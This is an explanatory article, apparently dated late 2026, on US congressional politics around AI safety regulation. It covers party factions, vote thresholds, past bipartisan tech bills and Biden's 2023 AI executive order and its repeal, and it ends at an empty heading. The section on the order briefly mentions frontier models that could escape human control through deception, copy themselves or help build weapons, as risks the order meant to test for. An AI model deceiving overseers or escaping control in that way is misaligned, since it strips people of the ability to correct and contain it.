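# Left-right coalitions for AI safety regulation in the United States

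## The parties, their factions and the votes a federal AI law needs

AI safety regulation means rules to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as mandatory testing, incident reporting, outside audits or limits on release. In the United States, the debate is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies make. Majorities of Republican and Democratic voters say in polls that they want AI regulated. Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 74% of Americans thought the government was doing too little. Yet as of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law regulating frontier AI, and most Republican leaders have resisted one.

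### What the proposals would require

Some of the proposals would require little of companies. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described a plan from Senate Republican leader John Thune of South Dakota and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would require companies to test their models for catastrophic risks and report the results. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) covered a stricter proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, from a California Democrat and a Texas Republican. The act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a working way to suspend them or shut them down, and three senior federal officials could step in if a system was causing harm.

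Others want the government to decide whether a model can be released. In May 2026, Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter asking the president to require testing and government approval before release. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas go furthest. They would ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and imprison violators for up to 20 years.

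Some states have passed AI laws of their own, and a separate dispute is over preemption, which means a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. A bill can pair preemption with new federal rules. According to the Washington news outlet NOTUS, one House bill of mid-2026 would have set some national safety guidelines and stopped states from regulating AI developers. The moratorium that the Senate voted down 99–1 in 2025 would have blocked most state AI rules for ten years without setting federal rules in their place.

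### Counting the votes

A bill passes the House of Representatives by simple majority. In the Senate, a minority can usually block a bill by refusing to end debate, a practice called the filibuster. As Mesa explained in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, ending debate takes 60 of 100 votes, so 41 senators can stop a bill that the other 59 support. The president may then veto the bill, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

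In the Congress that ends on January 3, 2027, Republicans hold 53 Senate seats and Democrats hold 47, counting two independents who caucus with them. The House has 217 Republicans, 214 Democrats, one independent who left the Republican Party in March 2026, and three vacant seats.

The November 2026 elections changed this a great deal. Democrats will have 56 senators from January, according to *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (Greene, 2026). They have won 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with two Louisiana runoffs due on December 12, according to *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (Commander, 2026).

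If every Democrat votes for a bill and every member turns up, the bill needs this many Republicans:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed now | Republicans needed from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 217 of 432 now, 218 of 435 in January | 3 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 of 100 | 13 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 288 of 432 now, 290 of 435 in January | 74 | 30 |
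| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 20 | 11 |

(The independent counts as a Republican here. If Democrats win both Louisiana runoffs, 30 becomes 28.)

The 3 in the first row makes the bill's chances look better than they are, because the Speaker largely controls which bills reach the floor. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that he would recall the House to vote on AI rules "if we had the solution", but he did not think Congress had it.

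The assumption that every Democrat will vote yes is also optimistic. In the new House it hardly matters, since Democratic leaders could lose 42 of their own members and still pass a bill. *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026) quotes the political scientist Michele Swers, who said that a small group within a party can "wield a lot of influence" when the majority is narrow. That will still be true in the Senate, where each Democrat who defects raises the number of Republicans needed by one. Several of the new Democratic senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states such as Kansas and Texas.

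A simple majority of senators can change the filibuster rule, but Democrats disagree about whether to do so, and Chuck Schumer, whom Democratic senators re-elected as leader on December 1, has not committed himself. Budget bills are exempt from the filibuster, though strict rules limit what they can contain. A pending proposal from Senators Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, bears directly on left-right coalitions because it would let bipartisan bills through on a simple majority while keeping the 60-vote threshold for others. The proposal needs 67 votes to be adopted.

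Trump still holds the veto until January 2029, and he said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. From January, the hardest step for a bill will therefore be getting his signature rather than passing the Senate. Passing the Senate would take four of the 44 Republican senators, which is a modest target, and bills with Republican sponsors already exist. To override a veto, 11 Republican senators and 30 House Republicans would have to break with Trump, a quarter of the party's senators and about a sixth of its representatives.

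Democrats plan many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), but McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected stiff opposition from the administration. To become law before 2029, a bill will need either Trump's consent or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

### The Republican factions

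Republicans are divided over AI. In *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, written for the conservative Daily Signal, Mitchell (2026) mapped the groups competing for the president's attention. Some people belong to two of these groups.

The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials allied with Trump who want rapid AI development with few rules. Its best-known figures are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who served as Trump's AI adviser. In December 2025 Trump signed an order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told Sacks and another adviser to draft federal legislation that would preempt those laws.

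Free-market conservatives usually vote the same way for an older reason, their distrust of regulators in any industry. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas would let AI companies apply for waivers from existing federal rules, and he wants federal law to override state AI laws because he thinks 50 different sets of state rules could stifle the industry.

The populist right distrusts large technology companies and puts workers, families and national sovereignty first. Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri are its leading voices on AI. Bannon talks mostly about young people losing entry-level jobs. Joe Allen, a writer in the same camp, wants states to "throw sand in the gears" of the companies, so federal preemption of state laws would be close to the worst outcome for him.

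Religious and family conservatives are concerned first with children and human dignity. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies wants a government working group on technology and the family, and a council that would bring religious Americans into AI policy. He thinks Silicon Valley lacks the wisdom to settle moral questions by itself.

The China hawks want to keep American chips and AI out of Chinese hands, and they fought the administration over sales of Nvidia's chips to China. They could support or oppose safety rules. Hawley is a hawk and favors regulation. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute wants companies held accountable, but not so strictly that the United States loses the AI race.

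Tim Estes, founder of AngelQ, which uses AI to make the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that the groups at odds with the tech right make up "80% plus" of Trump's base. He offered no data for the figure, but if it is even roughly right, it is odd that the tech right has won so often.

In *The Devil You Know*, published in late 2025, the AI-policy writer Anton Leicht argues that the tech right brought Trump expert staff, business ties, economic credibility, ideas and campaign money, but almost no voters. He thinks the money matters less than people suppose. Software engineers are few and cluster around San Francisco, in a state Republicans will not win anyway. The Christian right and the jobs populists bring blocs of voters in states the party needs, so members of Congress have to listen to them. A group without voters does best on questions that few voters care about, as AI used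 to be, because the president can hand it a victory without annoying anyone else in the coalition.

The same reasoning explains why Sacks, a member of the tech right, attacked AI safety advocates harder than he attacked the populists, even though the advocates like technology more than most of its critics do. Leicht argues that the Republican Party had no AI safety senators, so the attacks did Sacks no political harm, while a similar attack on people worried about jobs or children would have started a fight inside the party.

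Leicht expected the tech right to weaken as AI became an issue of jobs, children and electricity bills. A super PAC, a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums, had frightened politicians on cryptocurrency, which few voters cared about. He doubted that one could do the same on AI.

The prediction looks half right so far. The populists have grown louder and better organized. But in September 2026, with AI in the headlines daily, Trump was still dismissing safety warnings as talk of "things that won't happen", and Johnson was repeating Sacks's arguments on television. The veto may explain much of this. Swing-state voters give a faction power over Congress, but a faction that has persuaded the president doesn't need them unless Congress can override his veto.

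### The conservative case against regulation

Opponents of new rules have arguments that do not depend on donations, starting with lost innovation. Representative Tom McClintock of California told NOTUS that AI offered "a quantum leap in the quality of life for all mankind", and that less government involvement would be better. Opponents also argue that rules written early will be bad, because legislators are guessing about a technology that changes every few months. Johnson made that point in warning Congress against rushing into rules it does not yet understand. People harmed by a delayed medicine or a company that never opened will not know what they missed, so nobody lobbies for them.

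Another objection is competition with China. Cruz argues that the values of whichever nation wins the AI race will dominate the technology, and Representative Vince Fong of California fears that regulating now would keep America from gaining AI's benefits. The objection is stronger the more a bill would slow American firms, so it is a strong argument against a pause but a much weaker one against requiring incident reports.

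Another argument against regulation is that it protects the companies it is supposed to restrain, because Google or OpenAI can pay for a compliance department that a startup can't afford. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) describes this view and quotes the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which warned against a "government-protected cartel". Perault runs AI policy at that firm, so he is hardly neutral. But the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group on the left, made much the same complaint. The suspicion had some basis, since by the time a Democratic senator proposed a federal AI agency, the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft had already floated similar ideas. Sacks put the argument bluntly in September 2026, when he said that if the leading companies think AI is moving too fast, they can slow themselves down. The usual reply is that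 a company that slows down alone falls behind the others, and a common rule would remove that disadvantage.

The last worry is speech, because chatbots answer political questions and an agency that can punish "harmful" answers could decide that conservative opinions are harmful. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wants federal AI rules, lists "conservatives" beside children among the people her bill would protect. The objection applies strongly to rules on misinformation or bias, but only weakly to a requirement to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

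### The Democrats

Basu found Democrats in September agreed that AI was an urgent issue but had no shared idea of what to do about it. Even those who worry mainly about catastrophe range from Sanders and Casar, with their proposed ban, to Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who asked OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews.

Others care more about the harm AI is doing now. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts has a bill against algorithms that discriminate in decisions such as hiring and housing. Casar, who is also in this group, would bar companies from using personal data to set an individual's prices or wages. Organized labor is a major Democratic constituency. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine said that members whose constituents are losing jobs cannot answer that they are "pro-business".

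Consumer-protection Democrats are working on narrower measures. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has drafted a bill that would require AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, to safeguard the user's data. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce it.

Other Democrats want to stay on good terms with the industry, or at least not get in its way. Some share the Republican worry about China. Another reason is campaign money. Casar said consultants were telling their clients to avoid the subject altogether, for fear that an AI super PAC would spend millions against them.

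### What members of Congress have said

In May 2024, Mehlman and Perault expected AI to cut across the old party lines, which was reasonable at the time. House leaders had appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and all 24 members signed its 85 recommendations that December.

This had changed by mid-2026. Anusha Mathur, an editor at NOTUS, tried to record where every member of Congress stood on AI. She used public statements and AI bills to sort members into "critical", "positive" or "mixed", then emailed all of them to check. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. She found enough to classify 256 members, just under half of Congress. Among those, nearly 70% of Republicans were positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% in each party took the opposite view.

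About a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after their staff sent anxious messages. The only Republican office to object wanted its boss marked as more positive.

Mathur calls her method subjective, and Republicans who like AI don't necessarily oppose regulating it. No Republican she talked to opposed all regulation. Still, her figures can be compared with the vote counts. If fewer than 15% of Republicans in the next Congress are critical of AI, that means at most 6 senators and 25 representatives. Six senators would be enough to break a filibuster, but neither number would be enough to override a veto. A veto-proof coalition would also need Republicans who like AI but want it regulated anyway.

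### Framing, party cues and messengers

Advocates who hope to win over those Republicans often put their faith in better communication, which can mean several different things.

Framing a policy means presenting it in terms of a particular concern. Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky told NOTUS that AI is "a China issue". A listener who accepts that will judge a testing requirement by whether it helps Beijing, while someone who hears the same requirement described as child protection will ask whether it protects children.

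A party cue is a signal that a party or its leader supports or opposes a policy. People may rely on the cue instead of the policy's details. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that Trump's early decision to take a hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". Trump's "hoax" posts of September 2026 were a cue to Republican voters as well. The effect of a cue is hard to observe, because a Republican who agrees with the president may have already held that view.

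A messenger effect occurs when an argument becomes more or less persuasive because of who makes it. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican candidate for senator in Michigan, said in September that a warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Activists had been saying so for years, so Rogers may have been persuaded because Amodei was talking about his own product. Rogers may also have been responding to the argument itself, or to the voters of a swing state two months before an election.

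## Technology bills that won both parties, and some that still failed

Distrust of large technology companies produced some odd partnerships in Congress before AI safety became a cause there. Mehlman and Perault mention Klobuchar and Hawley on antitrust, and Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on children's online safety. Bipartisan bills later won huge majorities in committee or on the floor. Some became law, but others with almost as much support never reached a final vote.

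### The Take It Down Act

In October 2023 Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and Francesca Mani, a 15-year-old in New Jersey, each learned that classmates had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. Their schools and the social media platforms did almost nothing, according to *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* (Chow, 2025). Berry's mother contacted Ted Cruz's office, which drafted the Take It Down Act, and Klobuchar led the effort on the Democratic side. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or AI-made, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. It places no duties on the companies that build AI models, which may be why Cruz, who is wary of AI regulation, could write it.

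The TAKE IT DOWN Act took two attempts to pass, though almost nobody in Congress opposed it. The Senate passed it unanimously in the previous Congress, but the House never voted on it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. In December 2024, lawmakers tried to add it to a spending deal, but the deal collapsed after Elon Musk and Trump urged Congress to reject it.

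Cruz became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee the next month, and his staff worked to ensure that technology companies would not object. Meta and Snapchat supported the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an AI advocacy group that backed the bill, told Chow that companies could accept it because it did not change Section 230, the law that protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. The bill relied on the existing powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over unfair business practices. The Senate passed it unanimously again in February 2025. In March Melania Trump held an event for it with Berry and Mani, and on April 28 the House passed it 409–2. President Trump signed it in May.

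A spokesperson for Cruz credited the First Lady with the speed of the House vote, and said that the biggest challenge with such bills is getting floor time. This account fits the facts, though a senator's office has reason to flatter the president's wife. House members probably needed no more persuading in 2025 than in 2024, but their leaders had to schedule a vote.

The act had critics, but every Democrat who voted supported it. Twelve organizations, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned that it could suppress lawful speech. Trump alarmed free-speech advocates by saying he would use the law on his own behalf, The 19th (2025) reported. Democrats doubted that the FTC could enforce it after staff cuts and the removal of two commissioners. Thomas Massie of Kentucky, one of the two Republicans who voted no, called it "a slippery slope, ripe for abuse", according to the television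 station WKBW.

### The TikTok law

Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, sponsored the law that forced the sale of TikTok. Together they led the House select committee on China. The law had no identifiable victims behind it, but its sponsors feared that the Chinese government could make ByteDance, TikTok's owner, hand over Americans' data or change what Americans saw. ByteDance had to reduce its stake in the American business to less than 20%, according to Bloomberg Law's *What the TikTok Deal Means for the App's Future in US* (2026). Otherwise, American app stores and hosting companies would have to drop the app.

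The House passed the first version 352–65 in March 2024. Six days earlier Trump, who was about to secure the Republican nomination, had come out against a ban, arguing that it would help Facebook. Republicans still voted for the bill 197–15, which suggests that those in Congress don't always follow their party's leader, at least when he is out of office and the party has spent years warning about China. Democrats voted for it 155–50. Supporters in both parties talked about national security, while many of the Democratic opponents saw a threat to free speech and to the young people and small businesses that used the app.

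When the Senate hesitated, Speaker Johnson put a revised version of the bill that gave ByteDance longer to sell into a foreign-aid package. The House passed the measure containing it 360–58. The Senate passed the whole package 79–18, a vote that partly reflects support for aid to Ukraine and Israel. Joe Biden signed the package in April 2024.

The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Three days later Trump, who was back in office and had come to like the app, ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending the order. TikTok was still widely available ten months after the ban was due (Techdirt, *The TikTok 'Ban' Continues To Be One Of The Biggest Turds*, 2025). The sale closed on January 22, 2026, one day before the last of Trump's deadlines, according to Caixin Global (2026).

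ByteDance kept 19.9%, just inside the limit. It would also keep managing e-commerce, advertising and marketing on the American app, according to the television station KION. In July the Justice Department cleared TikTok for government devices again, which one senator called "deeply concerning" (Combs, 2026). Some members of Congress doubt that the sale solved the problem. A House select committee plans to question the company on December 15 about possible Chinese influence over its algorithm, according to Kommersant (2026), citing *The Information*.

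Both final votes exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the president still declined to enforce the law for a year. The same could happen to a frontier AI law that Congress passed over Trump's objections if only his administration could enforce it.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

Blackburn and Blumenthal introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022, after a former Facebook employee leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Its central provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable steps to keep the design of their products from causing certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety. Parents whose children had died after online bullying, sexual extortion or drug sales lobbied for the bill in person, and the Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024.

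Both sides worried from the start that the bill would restrict speech, but they were concerned about different kinds of speech. Gay and transgender advocacy groups expected Republican state attorneys general to treat material about gender as harmful to children. Blackburn had added to that fear in a 2023 interview, when she named "protecting minor children from the transgender in this culture" as a conservative priority shortly before she brought up the bill. Her office said the two remarks were unrelated. In early 2024 the sponsors gave the FTC sole authority to enforce the duty of care, and several of the groups dropped their opposition.

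House Republicans, however, distrusted the FTC under Biden's appointees and worried that it would treat conservative or anti-abortion posts as harmful. Rand Paul of Kentucky, one of the three senators who voted no, asked whether platforms would have to hide news about climate change because it makes young people anxious.

Johnson never brought the Senate bill to a vote. In December 2024 its sponsors reworked it with X, Musk's social media company, and Musk and Donald Trump Jr. endorsed the new version. Even with such prominent conservative support, Johnson said he supported the principle but found the details problematic.

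The House passed its own version in June 2026, inside a larger package called the KIDS Act. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), a committee had approved the package in March on a party-line vote. Its Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, then reached a deal with its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, to add privacy protections for minors and change the preemption language so that states could pass stricter laws. Pallone defended the deal as "a floor, not the ceiling". The package needed two-thirds of those voting and passed 267–117, 11 votes more than required. It is unclear how many Democrats were won over by the change on state laws and how many by the privacy protections.

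The House text has no duty of care and would require platforms only to have "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms, including threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales. Blumenthal called it "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026), and Blackburn said the duty of care was non-negotiable. The Senate bill had 76 co-sponsors, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). The argument no longer followed party lines, with Guthrie and Pallone on one side and Blackburn, Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, on the other.

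Outside Congress, the industry group NetChoice found constitutional faults in both texts but thought the Senate's was much worse, calling it a "disastrous censorship regime". Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the House bill would lead platforms afraid of liability to start checking users' ages with driver's licenses or facial scans.

In early June, weeks before the House vote, the White House was offering to accept the Kids Online Safety Act and other online safety laws if Congress would block state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). Blackburn was working with the White House on such a package.

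A Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act on August 5 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*), but the two chambers still had to settle their differences. By mid-November, advocates were hoping to attach a different measure to the annual defense bill, one that would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). More than two years after the 91–3 vote, the Kids Online Safety Act is still not law.

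### The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024

Two federal privacy bills failed for reasons that had little to do with fears about speech. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have limited the personal data that companies could collect and let people see and delete their data. Pallone, who then chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, its senior Republican, negotiated a compromise. Republicans would get a national standard that would override most state privacy laws, and Democrats would get a limited right for individuals to sue. The committee approved the bill 53–2.

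Both no votes came from California Democrats, whose state had one of the strongest privacy laws in the country. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a Californian, said the bill did not guarantee the same protections as California's law, and never brought it to the floor. Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. Democrats controlled both chambers at the time, so Republicans were not responsible for the bill's failure.

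In 2024 Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers tried again with the American Privacy Rights Act, which would have given individuals a stronger right to sue. This time Republicans objected, including House leaders and Cruz, who thought the bill would enrich trial lawyers. A revised draft dropped the provisions against discriminatory algorithms. Civil-rights groups then withdrew their support, and the House leaders still objected. On June 27 McMorris Rodgers canceled the committee vote minutes before the meeting was due to start.

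| Bill | Most support it won | Who could enforce it | Effect on state laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | House 409–2, Senate unanimous | Federal prosecutors, FTC | None | Law in May 2025 |
| TikTok law | House 360–58, Senate 79–18 | Justice Department | None | Law in April 2024, not enforced for a year |
| Kids Online Safety Act (2024 Senate text) | Senate 91–3 | FTC, with states enforcing some parts | Stricter state laws allowed | No House vote |
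| Privacy bill of 2022 | House committee 53–2 | FTC, states, individuals | Overrode most | No floor vote |
| Privacy bill of 2024 | House subcommittee, by voice vote | FTC, states, individuals | Overrode most | Committee vote canceled |

### Do concrete harms and sympathetic victims explain it?

A common explanation for this record is that technology bills pass when the harm is concrete, the victims are sympathetic and the bill creates no large regulator. The Take It Down Act meets all three conditions. The failure of the privacy bills also fits this explanation, since few people can point to a specific time a data broker harmed them.

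The Kids Online Safety Act does not fit this pattern. It stalled even though parents held up photographs of their dead children at a Senate hearing and an existing agency would have enforced it.

The DEFIANCE Act, led by the Democrats Dick Durbin and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, is an even closer test. It would let victims of AI-made intimate images sue the people responsible. It addresses the same harm to the same victims as the Take It Down Act, and it needs no regulator. During Biden's presidency, it seemed the more likely of the two to pass, according to Chow. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but as of mid-November the House had not taken it up, Mollenkamp reported. Perhaps House Republicans dislike creating new lawsuits, or perhaps nobody with a chairmanship like Cruz's or influence like Melania Trump's has pushed for it.

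Congress passed the TikTok law because of what China might do with the app, even though well over 100 million Americans used it. The government acknowledged in court that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States.

The claim about regulators is harder to check because none of these bills would have created a new agency. The 2022 privacy bill came closest, with a new bureau inside the FTC. But politicians in both parties have resisted creating a new agency. Mehlman and Perault describe how Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, argued for giving existing agencies more resources instead of creating one for AI.

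The two bills that became law also each required a definite act. The Take It Down Act requires websites to take down a picture within 48 hours, and the TikTok law required ByteDance to sell. The duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act depends on an official's judgment about what makes teenagers anxious, so anyone who distrusts the official has reason to distrust the bill. The privacy bills would have imposed obligations on companies across the economy. The successful bills also had backers who could get them onto the floor, and they faced little opposition from American companies. Meta and Snapchat supported the Take It Down Act, and TikTok's American competitors stood to gain from a ban. There are too few bills to tell which of these explanations is right, but any of them explains the TikTok law better than sympathy for victims does.

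### How AI safety bills compare

The case for an AI safety bill is most like the case for the TikTok law. Both concern a few companies and a severe harm that has mostly not happened yet, and the public can't easily check the evidence. Congress is evidently willing to act on a warning. But the TikTok law put its burden on a Chinese company, while rules for frontier AI would burden American companies that many Republicans are counting on to keep the country ahead of China. The rivalry with China that helped pass the TikTok law is now one of the main arguments against regulating AI.

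An AI safety bill's chances depend heavily on how it is drafted. A requirement to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days resembles the 48-hour rule in the Take It Down Act, because a company can tell whether it has complied. Requiring companies to take reasonable care against catastrophe is closer to the duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act, which the House refused to accept. It would have one advantage over that bill, though, because neither party has much speech about bioweapons that it wants to protect.

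The dispute over state privacy laws has recurred with AI almost unchanged. Companies again want one national standard, and many Democrats again refuse to give up state protections for weaker federal ones. The compromise that Guthrie and Pallone reached, a federal minimum that states may exceed, can win Democratic support, but it gives companies much less of what they want and so less reason to support a federal law.

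Democrats have also had a reason to hold out. In March 2026 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who was helping to write his party's AI plan, thought the party should wait for the next Congress, when it might have more leverage, according to *Tech* (2026), on his office's website. The November elections have since given Democrats that leverage.

Enforcement may be the hardest problem for drafters to solve. The Take It Down Act and the TikTok law both rely on federal agencies, and Trump has shown that a president can decline to enforce such a law. An AI law would be much harder to ignore if state attorneys general or individuals could bring cases. But the right of individuals to sue helped defeat both privacy bills, and Republicans who would accept a testing requirement might reject one enforced through lawsuits.

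## Biden's 2023 executive order and its repeal

On October 30, 2023, Joe Biden signed an executive order that set the first federal requirements for developers of frontier AI, without a vote in Congress. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. AI safety was not associated with either party when Biden signed the order, but by the time Trump revoked it, many Republicans in Washington treated the subject as one of Biden's causes.

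### What the order required of developers

The strictest parts of Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: a model that made it much easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons, one that could find and exploit software flaws in many targets, and one that could escape human control through deception.

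Companies developing such models had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from intruders. They had to report who held a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, and what they had done about any problems. Until federal testing guidance was ready, they had to include the results of any tests of whether a model could copy itself, break into software or help someone make a biological weapon.

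The Commerce Department was to decide which models the reporting rules would cover. Until then, they covered any model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over private industry for national defense.

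The order did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model. A company could report that its model had helped testers plan a biological attack and still release it. Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures, quoted in Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024), described the order as mostly "information gathering", which is a fair description of its rules for developers.

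### Equity and civil rights

Those rules took up only a few of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register. The order also covered workers, privacy, competition, skilled immigration and the government's own use of AI. One of its eight guiding principles was that AI policy must be consistent with "my Administration's dedication to advancing equity and civil rights", and a whole section carried out that principle. The attorney general had to report on the use of AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing. The Labor Department had to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI, and housing officials had to publish similar guidance on tenant-screening software. A health task force had to plan for the "incorporation of equity principles" in medical AI.

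Much of this concerned how agencies should apply existing civil-rights laws, and none of it prescribed what chatbots should say about politics. But the order's definition of red-teaming, a form of safety testing, gave "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as its first example of a flaw to look for. A Republican who distrusted the equity section could therefore find the same idea in the safety testing, even though the tests that companies initially had to report were about weapons, hacking and loss of control.

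### The "woke AI" charge

About five weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it. At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, he said he would also "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. He claimed that Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's homeland security secretary, had used AI to censor political speech.

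The order had little to do with censorship. Defense One pointed out that it did not address how social media companies moderate posts, apart from encouraging watermarks and standards for AI-made content. But Republicans were already angry about federal officials' contacts with those companies over disinformation, and the order's opening paragraph listed "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation" among AI's dangers. To people who thought "disinformation" was an official word for conservative opinion, the order looked like further censorship.

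In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, which it said "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Republicans would instead support "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The party did not explain which left-wing ideas it meant or what policies would follow from human flourishing.

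Later that month the Senate Commerce Committee took up a group of AI bills. Ted Cruz, then its senior Republican, proposed an amendment to rescind the order, which failed 14–12 on a party-line vote, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). He had more success with a bill from Maria Cantwell, the committee's Democratic chairwoman, that would have given the AI Safety Institute, an office at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a permanent legal basis. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill, according to Transformer, a publication about AI policy.

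Cruz's "no woke AI" amendment would have barred federal agencies from issuing rules or guidance that AI should be "designed in an equitable way". Democrats had the votes to stop it, but the committee adopted it (Nextgov, *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships*, 2024). The committee then approved Cantwell's bill with the ban in it. Critics told IT Brew (2024) that Cruz was trying to undo the protections in Biden's order.

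Cruz's objections to the bill went beyond equity. According to MeriTalk, he said Cantwell's bill would write a "radical AI Safety Institute" into law. In his opening statement, which the committee's Republicans published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said AI's existential dangers were "all theoretical" and AI companies were placing former employees in government to write rules that would keep out competitors. He mocked the idea of a bureaucracy to stop AI from "spreading disinformation, promoting bias, accelerating climate change" and annihilating the human race. By listing these together, he invited conservatives to dismiss the last danger along with the first three. He offered his own Take It Down Act as an example of an AI law he could support.

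### The revocation

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order along with 77 other orders and memoranda in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Trump administration, 2025). The AI order is listed between one on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Nine of the 78 titles contain the word "equity". In his introduction, Trump attacked diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism", but he gave no specific reason for revoking the AI order.

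Three days after repealing Biden's order, Trump issued a second order stating that America needed AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and setting a policy of strengthening the country's "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy. Fortune (2025) noted that Trump did not name any existing policy that was holding AI back.

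An unnamed trade-association official had predicted in Defense One that repeal would change little, because many of the order's deadlines had already passed. The exception was the reporting requirement for developers, which had no end date. The most important thing Trump ended was therefore a duty to tell the government about dangerous capabilities, although he had campaigned against censorship and left-wing ideas. Some of his allies probably wanted this result, since Politico had reported that some technology companies and Republicans wanted to stop Biden from using the Defense Production Act to require such reports.

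After Biden's order was repealed, Republicans continued to raise the charge of bias they had made against it. Trump signed another order, on "woke AI", later in 2025, and Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the Senate Commerce Committee that bias in language models had been a big concern for the president. In 2026 Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill that would let Americans seek redress when federal agencies censor speech on AI platforms, according to *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*, on her office's website.

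### Republican opinion before the order

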